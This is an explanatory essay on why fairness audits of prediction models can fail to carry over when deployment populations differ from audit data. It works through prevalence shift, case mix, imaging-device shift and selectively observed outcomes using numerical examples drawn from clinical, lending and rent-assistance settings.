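# Limits of fairness audits when deployment populations differ from training data

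## What a fairness audit measures, and on whom

A fairness audit measures how a model's errors or decisions differ between groups of people and ends in a verdict or a report. The model might estimate which patients will die, which defendants will reoffend or which job applicants deserve an interview. An auditor runs it on records that usually include each person's group and true outcome, calculates the same metric for every group and compares the results. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, call this comparison a "disaggregated evaluation" and reserve "audit" for a broader official examination that also covers procedures and documents. Most of the literature uses "audit" for the comparison.

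Each group needs separate figures because an overall figure can hide a model's complete failure on one of them. Barocas and colleagues give the example of 100 records, 90 from group A and 10 from group B. A model that is right about everyone in A and wrong about everyone in B is 90 percent accurate overall.

An audit involves up to three populations. The training population supplied the records from which the model learned. The audit population supplies the records used to measure the gap, which is the difference between two groups on one chosen metric. The deployment population is the people on whom an organisation uses the model. In technical papers, the population behind the data is called the "source" and the deployment population the "target". Very often the audit population is a random subset of the training data, while the deployment population comes from a different place or from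 a few years later.

### The decision and the groups

Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues (October 2026) give an example of an audit in *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements do not measurably improve 30-day*. They trained a model on MIMIC-IV, a public database from one Boston hospital, to predict death in hospital within 30 days of admission to intensive care, using only what staff had recorded in the first six hours. They then checked its performance by race, sex, age and type of intensive care unit.

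An auditor starts with the decision the model will inform and the harm a mistake would do. Ismukhamedova and colleagues envisaged uses in triage, monitoring and conversations with families. If a ward uses the score to choose whom to watch closely, the worst mistake is a low score for a patient who then dies. In a conversation with a family, an overestimate of the risk may do more damage. A second hospital can use the same score for the other purpose, so the deployment population matters even before the auditor computes any metrics. Barocas and colleagues distinguish audits of what happened to particular people in the past from audits meant to hold for people who will encounter the system later. The second kind is harder to design, and they consider most well-known evaluations exploratory because they are too loosely controlled to be conclusive.

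The auditor also has to choose which groups to compare. *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology* recommends starting from documented inequities in the disease at hand, such as the higher incidence of prostate cancer in Black men. Those inequities vary by place, and so do the categories in the records. The Boston audit used American race categories, with nearly a fifth of its patients under "Other/Unknown". Those categories would be poorly suited to patients at a Swiss hospital.

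### The measure

Most audits draw on four measures, defined below using an invented example. A model screens 1,000 people in each of two groups for a disease and flags those it predicts are ill.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Ill, missed | 100 | 40 |
| Healthy, flagged | 100 | 160 |
| Healthy, not flagged | 400 | 640 |

Prevalence, the share of a group that truly has the outcome, is 50 percent in A and 20 percent in B.

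Equalized odds requires the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in every group. The model passes because it flags 80 percent of ill people in both groups (400 of 500, and 160 of 200) and 20 percent of healthy people in both (100 of 500, and 160 of 800).

Demographic parity requires the model to give positive decisions at the same rate in every group. Here the model flags 50 percent of group A and 32 percent of group B, so it fails this test. The impact ratio, which is the lower rate divided by the higher, is 0.64. Under the four-fifths rule, which *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) traces to US employment guidance, a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact. The rule concerns decisions that people want, such as job offers, and would make little sense for a disease screen.

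Predictive parity requires positive predictions to be correct equally often in every group. The model fails this criterion too, because its positive predictions are correct 80 percent of the time in group A (400 of 500) and 50 percent of the time in group B (160 of 320).

Calibration measures whether the risk figures behind the flags match actual outcomes. Among people given a risk of 20 percent, about 20 percent should have the outcome. Suppose this model assigns a risk of 80 percent to everyone it flags and 20 percent to everyone else. Both figures are exact in A, but in B only 50 percent of the flagged people and about 6 percent of the rest have the outcome, so the model overstates the risk for everyone in B.

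Could a developer repair the failures and keep the success? To make flags in B correct 80 percent of the time while still catching 160 ill people, the model may raise only 40 false alarms among 800 healthy people. That is a false positive rate of 5 percent, against 20 percent in A, and equalized odds is gone. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this is arithmetic and no fault of a particular model. With *p* for prevalence, PPV for the share of positive predictions that are correct, and TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates,

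$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot\text{TPR}$$

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and true positive rate but differ in prevalence *p*, their false positive rates must differ. Demographic parity does no better in the example, because flagging 500 people in group B, where only 200 are ill, produces at least 300 false alarms.

The best-known case is COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The newsroom ProPublica reported in 2016 that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova examined the records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County and found both claims correct. Because 51 percent of the Black defendants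 and 39 percent of the white defendants reoffended, the labels could not be equally reliable for both groups without some imbalance in error rates.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a risk score can meet three conditions at once only if prevalence is equal in both groups or prediction is perfect: the score is calibrated within each group, its average is the same in both groups among people who have the outcome, and its average is the same in both among people who do not. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that when prevalence differs, a useful but imperfect score can satisfy at most one of three conditions: the same distribution of scores in both groups, the same distribution among people with the same outcome, and the same meaning for each score. They also prove that whenever the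 groups' data differ at all, a model can meet every criterion on a finite checklist and still violate some criterion that is not on it. I would be cautious about the practical importance of this last theorem, since the violated criterion may harm nobody.

Bell, Bynum and Drushchak (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, object that practitioners never need exact equality, and that many models satisfy supposedly incompatible criteria if small differences are allowed. This holds when prevalence differs only slightly between groups. If the same model, with its true positive rate of 80 percent and false positive rate of 20 percent, is used on two groups with prevalences of 10 and 12 percent, its flags are correct 31 and 35 percent of the time, and it flags 26 and 27 percent of people. A tolerance of five percentage points would let the model pass on every measure. With prevalences of 50 and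 20 percent, no reasonable tolerance would. How much the measures conflict therefore depends on the population, and a model that passes several at once in one city may be unable to do so in another.

Someone has to choose which fairness measure an audit uses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal rates of missed cases across groups for a screening test that leads to a second look, and calibration for a score that a physician reads. For detention, where a false positive is a person held without cause, it suggests equal false positive rates.

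Even a well-chosen measure can be hard to interpret. Ismukhamedova and colleagues relied mainly on AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). It was 0.955 for patients aged 18 to 49 and 0.853 for those aged 80 or over. The model may serve older patients badly, or their deaths may be harder to predict from six hours of records. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model generally performs unequally when the groups differ, so a performance gap measured on representative data does not by itself prove a defect.

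### The data, the threshold and the pass mark

Barocas and colleagues list four ways to get an audit dataset: reuse an existing one, scrape one, take records from the place where the system operates, or collect new data from volunteers. Reuse is the cheapest and the most likely to miss the deployment population. In their example, a shop counts customers with a wall-mounted camera, and an audit on well-lit, front-facing portraits would reveal little about how the system performs there. Records from the place of use avoid this problem as long as conditions there stay much the same, though they may contain too few people from some groups. Barocas and colleagues consider an audit's results meaningless, however careful its design, if the labels contain errors that nobody can trace.

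A decision threshold turns a predicted risk into an action, such as an alarm for every patient whose risk is above 20 percent. Developers tune the threshold on their own data, and *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) warns that a tuned rule may not carry over to a population where the disease is rarer or more common. The Boston audit set no threshold and compared AUROC and the calibration gap, which is the average predicted risk minus the observed death rate. Neither measures how many patients in each group an alarm at a given threshold would miss.

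Audits estimate fairness gaps from samples, so the estimates are uncertain. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) cites work in which ordinary sampling fluctuation reversed an audit's conclusion. Ismukhamedova and colleagues measured this uncertainty with the bootstrap. They redrew patients at random from the test data 1,000 times, recomputed the figures each time and reported the range that held the middle 95 percent of the results. For the 348 Hispanic patients, about 28 of whom died, AUROC was 0.878, with a range from 0.81 to 0.94. This range accounts for chance in which of Boston's patients were sampled, but not for how the results might change with a different kind of patient.

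The last step is to set a pass mark. The team flagged any group whose AUROC fell more than 0.03 below the overall 0.897, or whose calibration gap exceeded 0.02 in either direction. Five groups failed, including patients aged 80 or over and Black patients. The model overstated Black patients' risk by 2.4 percentage points on average. Hispanic patients passed, although the range for their AUROC extended far below the cutoff.

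Other auditors use different thresholds. *Accelerometry and dual-scale neighborhood indicators for screening of MoCA-defined cognitive impairment* tolerated differences in error rates of up to 0.10. In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) argue that the tolerable gap depends on the legal and ethical setting, and they offer separate tests for auditors most worried about false accusations and those most worried about missed violations. A threshold that suits one place may also not suit another, as the title of *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026) suggests.

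How an audit treats uncertainty can matter as much as the gap it measures. In *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026) award a model a "certificate of fairness" if the confidence interval for the gap contains zero. Small samples give wide intervals, which are more likely to contain zero, so a model passes more easily when the audit data include few people from a group. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) instead has the auditor fix every choice before looking at the data, and the model passes only if the whole interval lies inside the tolerance band.

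### Why a held-out test set resembles the training data

Developers usually train a model on part of their data and test it on the part they held back. Ismukhamedova and colleagues split the 65,366 Boston patients at random, with 45,756 for training, 9,804 for tuning and 9,806 for the final test and the audit. This guards against a model that has merely memorised its training cases, but not against one that relies on the hospital's own practices, because a random split puts the same practices in both the training and test data.

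In the Boston records, for example, staff measure unstable patients more often, so the number of entries in a chart helps predict risk. A linear model given only those counts, not the measured values, reached an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.731 for SOFA, a standard severity score based on physiology. A hospital with a different charting routine would produce different counts for equally sick patients, and no test on Boston patients could reveal that difference.

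When the team applied the full model elsewhere without retraining, AUROC fell from 0.897 to 0.833 in Bern, 0.774 at Stanford and 0.727 across 208 other US hospitals. Charting habits do not explain all of the loss, because much of it came from missing inputs. At the 208 hospitals, the team could reconstruct only 18.4 percent of the model's inputs. The table of results by race, sex and age covers only the Boston test patients.

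Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) add two difficulties in *Causality matters in medical imaging*. When developers repeatedly use the same test set, information from it leaks into the model and inflates the results. Records from deployment also generally arrive without confirmed outcomes, so a hospital may have no direct way to notice that performance has changed.

### Kinds of distribution shift

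Distribution shift is any difference between the audit and deployment populations in who the people are, what their records contain, or how their outcomes arise. Castro and colleagues name the main kinds of shift in medical imaging.

| What differs | Name | Clinical example |
|---|---|---|
| Who the people are | Population shift | A model learns from the brain scans of mostly older patients and then serves younger ones. |
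| How common the outcome is | Prevalence shift | A study enrols equal numbers of sick and healthy people, while the clinic sees mostly healthy ones. |
| How staff or machines record the inputs | Acquisition shift | Research scans come from a 3-tesla scanner and routine scans from a 1.5-tesla one. |
| How people assign the labels | Annotation shift | Senior radiologists label the scans at one hospital and trainees at another. |
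| How the disease shows itself | Manifestation shift | The same disease changes the anatomy differently in two populations. |
| Who enters the data | Sample selection | Doctors biopsy only suspicious moles, so ordinary moles never get a confirmed label. |

If only the mix of people changes, and the training data included every relevant kind of person, Castro and colleagues expect a well-fitted predictor to remain valid. They think correcting annotation or manifestation shift requires strong assumptions about what changed or, for annotation shift, laborious relabelling. Pfohl and colleagues stress that an auditor cannot detect the errors caused by selection from the observed data without already knowing how people came to be included.

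*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) defines two broader terms from the mathematical literature, covariate shift and label shift, within each group. Under covariate shift, the mix of recorded features changes, but people with the same features keep the same chance of the outcome. Label shift means that the outcome becomes more or less common, while the distribution of features among people with the same outcome stays the same. Chen and colleagues also prove that a fixed model's gap between groups cannot change unless the distribution changes in at least one group. An audit result would therefore still hold if nothing had changed, but auditors seldom know that. A hospital, employer or public agency with a favourable report has to decide what it can conclude from the audit about people who were not tested.

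## How a gap changes when the population changes

Every figure in a fairness audit is an average over the people in the data. The same model, with the same thresholds, can therefore pass in one population and fail in another. Each of the three invented examples in this section changes one thing: how common the outcome is, how severe the cases are, or which machine takes the images.

### Prevalence

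Suppose a city uses a model to offer rent assistance to households likely to fall behind on rent. An audit covers 1,000 households in each of two groups, A and B, and 20 percent of each group later fall behind. In both groups, the model selects 80 percent of those households and, wrongly, 10 percent of the rest. Then a factory that mostly employed members of group B closes, and the share of group B that falls behind rises to 40 percent. Assume for now that households that fall behind after the closure look the same in the city's records as those in the audit that fell behind.

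| | Group A | Group B, audit | Group B, after the closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall behind, selected | 160 | 160 | 320 |
| Fall behind, missed | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Keep up, selected | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| Keep up, not selected | 720 | 720 | 540 |
| Selection rate | 24% | 24% | 38% |
| Precision | 67% | 67% | 84% |

In the audit, the model satisfies demographic parity, predictive parity and equalized odds at once, which is possible because prevalence is equal in the two groups. After the closure, the impact ratio is 24/38, or 0.63, well below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule, and precision (positive predictive value) differs by 17 points between the groups. Equalized odds still holds, since the model selects 80 percent of the households that fall behind and 10 percent of the others in both groups, as it did before. Group B receives more offers because more of its households need them,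 so it isn't obvious that the model is unfair to anyone.

The selection rate *s* adds the true positives to the false positives. With *p* for prevalence,

$$s = p\cdot\text{TPR} + (1-p)\cdot\text{FPR} = \text{FPR} + p\,(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})$$

The selection rate is linear in *p*, with a slope equal to the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Here the slope is 0.7, so every 10 percentage points of extra prevalence add 7 points to the selection rate. If group A's prevalence is 20 percent, the model fails the four-fifths rule once group B's passes about 29 percent. The better a model separates the two kinds of household, the more its selection rate changes with prevalence. The rate stays constant only if the model can't separate them at all, because the slope is then zero.

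Precision is the share of true positives among everyone selected, *p*·TPR/*s*. It is easier to follow as odds:

$$\frac{\text{PPV}}{1-\text{PPV}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}$$

The last fraction is 8 in both groups. In group A, the odds of falling behind are 1 to 4, so the odds that a selected household falls behind are 8 times that, or 2 to 1. In group B, the odds of falling behind are now 2 to 3, so the odds for a selected household are 16 to 3.

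Calibration also changes. Group B's odds of falling behind have grown by a factor of 8/3, so by Bayes' rule the odds for each household in the group grow by the same factor. If the risk figures were exact at the time of the audit, group B households with a stated risk of 20 percent now fall behind 40 percent of the time, and those with a stated risk of 50 percent fall behind about 73 percent of the time. The figures for group A remain exact.

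In *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) prove theorems that formalize this pattern. They assume label shift within each group, meaning that prevalence may change by a different amount in each group, but people in the same group with the same outcome keep the same distribution of features. Under that assumption, equalized odds is invariant. A fixed model's score depends only on a person's features, so if the features of group B's positives have the same distribution as before, the same share of them scores above the threshold. The same argument applies to the negatives. Each group's true and false positive rates therefore stay exactly the same, even if the model uses a different threshold for each group. Each group's AUROC also stays the same.

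Demographic parity has no such protection. Write *D* for a group's true positive rate minus its false positive rate, and a prime for the new population. If the two selection rates are equal in both populations, subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$(p'_A - p_A)\,D_A = (p'_B - p_B)\,D_B$$

In the rent example, the left side is 0 and the right side is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, which matches the 14-point gap that opened. Asiaee and Aryan conclude that demographic parity cannot hold both before and after a change in prevalence unless the model is no better than chance in both groups or the changes in the two groups happen to balance. If the model separates outcomes equally well in both groups, the changes balance when prevalence moves by the same number of percentage points in each. Asiaee and Aryan also remark that proportional changes are harmless, but their theorem doesn't support that.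 With a slope of 0.7, doubling prevalence from 10 to 20 percent in one group and from 20 to 40 percent in the other adds 7 points to the first group's selection rate and 14 to the second's.

They prove a similar result for predictive parity, which can persist only if the changes in prevalence satisfy a nonlinear constraint. The odds formula shows that the odds of the outcome must change by the same factor in both groups. An equal ratio of true to false positive rates in both groups, which the theorem lists as a special case, is not enough. The rent model has a ratio of 8 in both groups, and its precision still diverges between them.

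In simulated data, Asiaee and Aryan varied prevalence in two groups and found that the equalized odds gap stayed near 0.03, while the gap in selection rates rose from almost nothing to more than 0.2. They also compared men with women in Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income. An unadjusted model's selection rates differed by 0.149 with prevalences of 20 and 25 percent in the two groups, and by 0.216 with prevalences of 8 and 45 percent. For this test they resampled people within each combination of group and outcome, which guaranteed that the theorem's assumption was true. The results confirm the algebra but can't show how often real populations change in this way.

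An organisation can restore demographic parity after a shift by setting new thresholds for each group, but other gaps may widen. In one of the simulations, the two groups' prevalences swapped from 30 and 50 percent to 50 and 30 percent. New thresholds cut the gap in selection rates from 0.106 to 0.020, but the equalized odds gap rose from 0.029 to about 0.15, and the gap in precision rose from 0.144 to about 0.23.

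The theorems also apply to a popular way of building fair models, which is to train the model so that its internal representation of a person contains no information about the person's group. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) show that removing all of this information would guarantee demographic parity, but that the guarantee no longer holds when prevalence changes. Removing it only among people with the same outcome gives equalized odds, which still holds after the change. Removing it entirely can also harm the model even before prevalence changes. On one Dutch dataset, it lowered AUROC from 0.90 to 0.71 and raised the equalized odds gap from 0.05 to 0.31.

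Asiaee and Aryan call equalized odds an attractive choice wherever prevalence is likely to change differently across groups. That is good advice if the harm is unequal error rates, but a city that cares mainly about who receives offers gains little from the stability of equalized odds. The advice also depends on true cases continuing to look the same, and in medicine they often don't.

### Case mix

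A second model screens for a disease. It catches 95 percent of severe cases and 60 percent of mild ones, and these figures are the same in groups A and B. In the audit data half of each group's cases are severe, so the true positive rate is 77.5 percent in both. At the hospital that buys the model, an outreach campaign has been finding the disease early in group B, and only 20 percent of that group's cases are severe. The true positive rate in group B is now

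$$0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.60 = 0.67$$

Group A stays at 77.5 percent, so the gap is 10.5 points. An auditor who tolerates differences of up to 10 points would pass the model on the first dataset and fail it on the second. Each 10-point difference between the groups in the share of severe cases adds 3.5 points to the gap, because the model's detection rates for severe and mild disease differ by 35 points.

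The invariance theorem is still correct, but it no longer applies because "has the disease" covers a range of conditions, and the people it covers in group B have changed.

Medical researchers call this the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) traces the idea to 1978 and explains the mechanism. Many diseases are defined by a cut-off on a continuous trait. Diabetes, for example, can be defined as a fasting glucose of at least 7.0 millimoles per litre. A test measures the trait with some error, so people whose true value is close to the cut-off are easily misclassified. The true positive rate therefore depends on how many of the sick are near the cut-off. The paper simulated two populations, each with one person in five ill. A test had a true positive rate of 85 percent in the population where the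 trait followed a single bell curve, and 98 percent in the one where the sick and the healthy formed two separate peaks.

Sliding the single bell curve up or down, so that the disease became more or less common, changed the true positive rate and the specificity (the share of healthy people whom the test clears) by as much as 30 percent. This is a problem for anyone relying on the invariance theorem, because when a whole group's glucose rises, prevalence rises and the mix of cases necessarily changes with it. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review that found a significant association between prevalence and one of the two rates in about a third of 23 meta-analyses of real diagnostic tests.

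A hypothetical case shows how much the choice of audit population can matter. A family doctor reads two reports on a test for bacterial infection. One compared patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and found a true positive rate and a specificity of 97 percent each. The other tested the general population and found a true positive rate of 72 percent and a specificity of 92 percent. If 10 percent of the doctor's own patients with symptoms have a bacterial infection, a positive result is correct 78 percent of the time by the first report's figures and 50 percent by the second's. Correcting for prevalence doesn't remove the difference, because both calculations already use the prevalence among the doctor's own patients.

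Some events that seem to change only prevalence probably change the case mix as well. Parikh and colleagues suggest that a disease may become more prevalent in one group because doctors adopt diagnostic criteria that fit the group better. But new criteria usually add people whom the old ones left out, and those people are likely to differ from the earlier cases. A change in prevalence alone is more plausible when more people are exposed to the same cause and fall ill in the same way.

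The model treats a mild case in group B exactly as it treats one in group A, so the 10.5-point gap may not be a fault in the model. Pfohl and colleagues propose a comparison that tests whether a difference between the populations explains such a gap. The auditor picks a factor that might explain it, reweights the whole population so that this factor has the same distribution as in the group under study, and compares the group's result with the reweighted one. With severity as the factor, the reweighted true positive rate is 67 percent, the same as group B's, so severity explains the entire gap.

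The right factor to match on depends on how the groups differ. For a model that doesn't use group membership, Pfohl and colleagues show that matching people on their features explains performance gaps if people with the same features have the same chance of the outcome in every group. Matching on the outcome explains the gaps if people with the same outcome have the same distribution of features in every group. Neither is generally enough when the disease presents differently across groups, as it does here once group B's cases are milder. Pfohl and colleagues also tried the method on US census survey data, comparing racial and ethnic groups. Features accounted for more of the performance gaps in predicting income than in predicting enrolment in public health insurance.

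An explained gap may still need a remedy, because the model misses a third of the ill people in group B whatever the reason. Matching on features can also mislead if the model is poor. Pfohl and colleagues warn that it cannot distinguish a gap that even the best model would have from one caused by a bad fit to the data. Forcing the true positive rates to be equal has a drawback too. Parikh and colleagues point out that if the two groups' cases differ in severity but a model must give them the same distribution of internal representations, it has to represent a milder case in one group like a more severe case in the other. A doctor could then no longer read the same score as the same degree of illness.

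### A hidden fault

In the third example, the model does treat one group worse, but only under conditions that are rare in the audit data. The model reads medical images from two devices. It catches 85 percent of group A's cases on either device, but for group B it catches 85 percent on device 1 and only 60 percent on device 2.

| Share of images from device 2 | True positive rate, group A | True positive rate, group B | Gap |
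|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 85% | 83.75% | 1.25 points |
| 60% | 85% | 70% | 15 points |

The gap is 25 points multiplied by device 2's share of the images. The audit hospital takes nearly all its images with device 1 and finds a gap of about one point. A hospital that takes most of its images with device 2 has a gap of 15 points, even though the disease and its prevalence are the same at both hospitals.

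A larger audit could still miss the fault. With 500 cases in each group, chance alone can move the measured gap by about 4.5 points in either direction, enough to hide a true gap of 1.25 points. Separating the results by device leaves only about 25 cases per group on device 2, but the gap among them is 25 points, just large enough to distinguish from chance. However, the auditor has to think to do this, and the records have to include which device took each image.

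An, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization*, give the general formula. If a factor such as equipment takes two values, and a share *q* of the images has the second value, then

$$\text{gap} = (1-q)\cdot\text{gap}_1 + q\cdot\text{gap}_2$$

In their illustration, *q* rises from 0.1 in the audit to 0.9 in use, so a model that is perfectly fair on the first kind of image and unfair on the second looks very fair in the audit and very unfair in use. They distinguish this from a harder problem, in which the deployment hospital has equipment that appears nowhere in the audit data. In that case *q* was zero in the audit, so gap₂ is unknown and reweighting the audit's results cannot determine it.

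Gaps with opposite signs can cancel in the formula. Suppose the model catches group B's cases 10 points more often than group A's on device 1 and 10 points less often on device 2. An audit with equal numbers of images from each device shows no gap, but any other mix produces one.

An and colleagues also prove that a model that is fair at every value of the factor stays fair when the shares of those values change, provided the factor has the same mix in both groups. The screening model in the previous example was equally good for both groups at every level of severity and still developed a gap, because the groups' cases differed in severity. Differences in equipment can also create a gap. Suppose a model catches 85 percent of cases in both groups on device 1 and 60 percent on device 2. If device 2 takes 10 percent of group A's images and 60 percent of group B's, the true positive rate is 82.5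 percent for group A and 70 percent for group B.

Real models do depend on how staff take the image. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a model on a public collection of 223,228 chest X-rays to recognise an enlarged heart. On the test images, its true positive rate was 48 percent for men and 46 percent for women, a gap few auditors would flag. The rate was 59 percent when the X-rays passed through the patient from back to front and 46 percent when they passed from front to back, which magnifies the heart's outline. Front-to-back images outnumbered the others by more than five to one. If those two rates held for both sexes at another hospital, and staff there took 80 percent of women's images and 20 percent of men's from front to back, the difference in view alone would produce a gap of about 8 points between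 men and women.

Bissoto and colleagues then used a clustering algorithm to sort the test images into 15 subgroups without using the patients' recorded characteristics. True positive rates ranged from 10 to 98 percent across these subgroups, compared with 39 to 60 percent across groups defined by the records. The new subgroups were linked more strongly to how staff had taken the image, such as the view, than to who the patient was. The wide range needs some caution because the algorithm also used the model's predictions. The subgroup with the 98 percent rate consists largely of images that the model had marked positive, and there it correctly cleared only 2 percent of the patients without an enlarged heart. Even so, some subgroups with similar recorded characteristics had very different results. In one pair, the true positive rates differed by 24 percentage points, so the recorded characteristics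 did not explain the difference.

Faults in the imaging can be hard to tell from difficulty in the task. *Intersectional Disentangling of Temporal and Acquisition Bias in Fetal Ultrasound* (2026) reports that the groups with the highest errors had extreme values of both pixel spacing (an image setting) and the time between scan and delivery. A clinic can improve pixel spacing but not the time to delivery. The errors of a standard formula based on fetal measurements also grew with the time to delivery, which suggests that much of the error comes from the difficulty of the prediction task. The deep learning model was about 1.5 times as sensitive to that interval as the formula, but more accurate in every subgroup. An auditor who looked only at demographic groups could mistake the effect of either factor for an effect of demography.

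### When a result carries over

*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) brings together three conditions, each of which is enough for one kind of result from the audit population to hold in the deployment population. *V* stands for the model's inputs, *Y* for the true outcome, *A* for the group and *S* for the population a person comes from. The expression *Y* ⊥ *S* | *V* means that *Y* is independent of *S* given *V*, so once a person's inputs are known, knowing their population gives no further information about the outcome.

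| What carries over | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| The error rate for given inputs | $Y \perp S \mid V$ | People with the same inputs have the same chance of the outcome in both populations. |
| The demographic parity gap | $V \perp S \mid A$ | Within each group, the inputs have the same distribution in both populations. |
| The equalized odds gap | $V \perp S \mid Y, A$ | Among people in the same group with the same outcome, the inputs have the same distribution in both populations. |

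The rise in prevalence breaks the conditions for error and for demographic parity. A household in group B with the same records as before is now more likely to fall behind, and the group's records as a whole contain more signs of trouble. The condition for equalized odds still holds because the example assumed it.

The change in case mix breaks all three. Group B's cases now have milder readings, so the distribution of inputs changes both among its cases and across the whole group. A mild reading is also more likely to mean disease than it was before, unless the inputs determine the diagnosis with certainty.

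The change of device breaks the conditions for demographic parity and equalized odds, because images from device 2 look different and there are now more of them. The condition for error can still hold. If each image reveals which device took it, and sick patients are as likely as healthy ones to be imaged with device 2, then a given image is equally likely to come from a sick patient in both hospitals, and the model is equally likely to be wrong about it. The average error still rises, because the model reads device 2 images badly and there are more of them. So this condition, despite its name, doesn't guarantee that the overall error rate or the gap between groups stays the same.

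All three examples break the condition for demographic parity, but a more realistic version of the factory closure preserves it. Households that suddenly lose a steady wage may have spotless payment records. Suppose the additional 200 households in group B that fall behind are indistinguishable in the data from households that keep up, so the model selects only 10 percent of them. It then selects 160 of the 200 that would have fallen behind anyway, 20 of the 200 new ones and 60 of the remaining 600. The total is 240, the same as before the closure and the same as in group A. Demographic parity still holds, but the true positive rate in group B has fallen from 80 to 45 percent, and an agency that monitored only selection rates would miss the drop.

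The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If prevalence in the rent example rose to 40 percent in both groups, the inputs would change in each group, but demographic parity would still hold because the two selection rates would rise by the same amount.

Several things often change at once, as Schrouff and colleagues found in both medical applications they studied. They give the example of a new imaging device that is easier for some groups to access. The device changes the images, which patients have them taken, and how ill those patients are, so all three conditions can fail together. Checking the condition for demographic parity requires only the inputs and group membership of people in the deployment population. The other two conditions involve the outcome, which deployment records often lack.

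## People missing from the data, and labels that mean different things

The calculations so far assumed that the audit data included everyone who belonged in it and recorded the real outcomes. But a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and police learn whether a pedestrian carries a weapon only if they search. Records also often contain a substitute for the real outcome, such as whether someone was arrested rather than whether they committed an offence. An auditor can't find either fault by examining the same records more closely, because the missing people and the real outcomes aren't in them.

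### Outcomes known only for some people

Suppose a lender receives applications from two groups, each with 1,000 creditworthy people (people who would repay). Their credit scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 in both groups. In the past, loan officers approved everyone in group A who scored above 20, but in group B only those who scored above 60. The lender therefore knows of 800 creditworthy people in A and 400 in B.

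The lender now builds a model. To treat the two groups fairly, it sets a separate threshold for each, so that the model approves 75 percent of the people in each group who are known to be creditworthy.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Known to the auditor | 800 | 400 |
| Threshold | 40 | 70 |
| Creditworthy people the model approves | 600 | 300 |
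| True positive rate in the audit | 75% | 75% |
| True positive rate among all applicants | 60% | 30% |

The audit finds no gap in true positive rates, but the real gap is 30 points. With a single threshold of 40, the model would have approved 60 percent of creditworthy people in each group, but the audit would have measured true positive rates of 75 percent for A and 100 percent for B. An auditor might have concluded that the model was biased against A.

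Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, call what is left after such an adjustment "residual unfairness". They write *Z* = 1 for people whose outcomes are in the data and *T* = 1 for people on whom the organisation will use the model. For either population *E*, the "inequity of opportunity" between groups *a* and *b* is the difference in their true positive rates:

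$$\varepsilon^{E}_{a,b} = P(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=1, A=a, E) - P(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=1, A=b, E)$$

Here *Y* = 1 is the favourable outcome, such as repaying, and *Ŷ* = 1 is the model's favourable decision. The adjustment makes this difference zero for *Z* = 1, and any difference remaining for *T* = 1 is residual unfairness. The residual unfairness equals the change in group *a*'s true positive rate between the two populations minus the change in group *b*'s. In the example, A's rate falls by 15 points and B's by 45, which leaves the 30-point gap.

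B's rate falls further because the loan officers approved weaker applications from group A but only the strongest from group B. The creditworthy people on record in B therefore have unusually high scores, and a threshold that suits them is too high for the rest of the group.

A better score would not solve this. Kallus and Zhou simulated 100,000 loan applicants and scored them with the best possible estimate of repayment from the recorded facts, excluding group membership. When they set thresholds to equalise the true positive rate among approved applicants, at any level from 58 to 95 percent, the disadvantaged group still did worse among all applicants.

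It can be hard to predict which group the models will disadvantage. In a second test, on credit card records, removing the cardholders with the lowest incomes led the adjusted models to disadvantage younger people. Removing those with the lowest income per dependent instead led the models to disadvantage older people.

Residual unfairness is absent in one special case, when a person's inclusion in the data depends only on the protected attribute. If the loan officers had approved 80 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B at random, regardless of score, the creditworthy people on record would have been a random sample of those in each group. The audit would have had fewer people from B and a wider margin of error, but no systematic error. Blatant prejudice applied equally to everyone in a group therefore distorts the audit less than prejudice that works through neighbourhood or income.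 The proof also requires that membership of the target population depend only on the group, and that outcomes be "missing at random", meaning that people with the same records have the same chance of the outcome whether or not it was observed.

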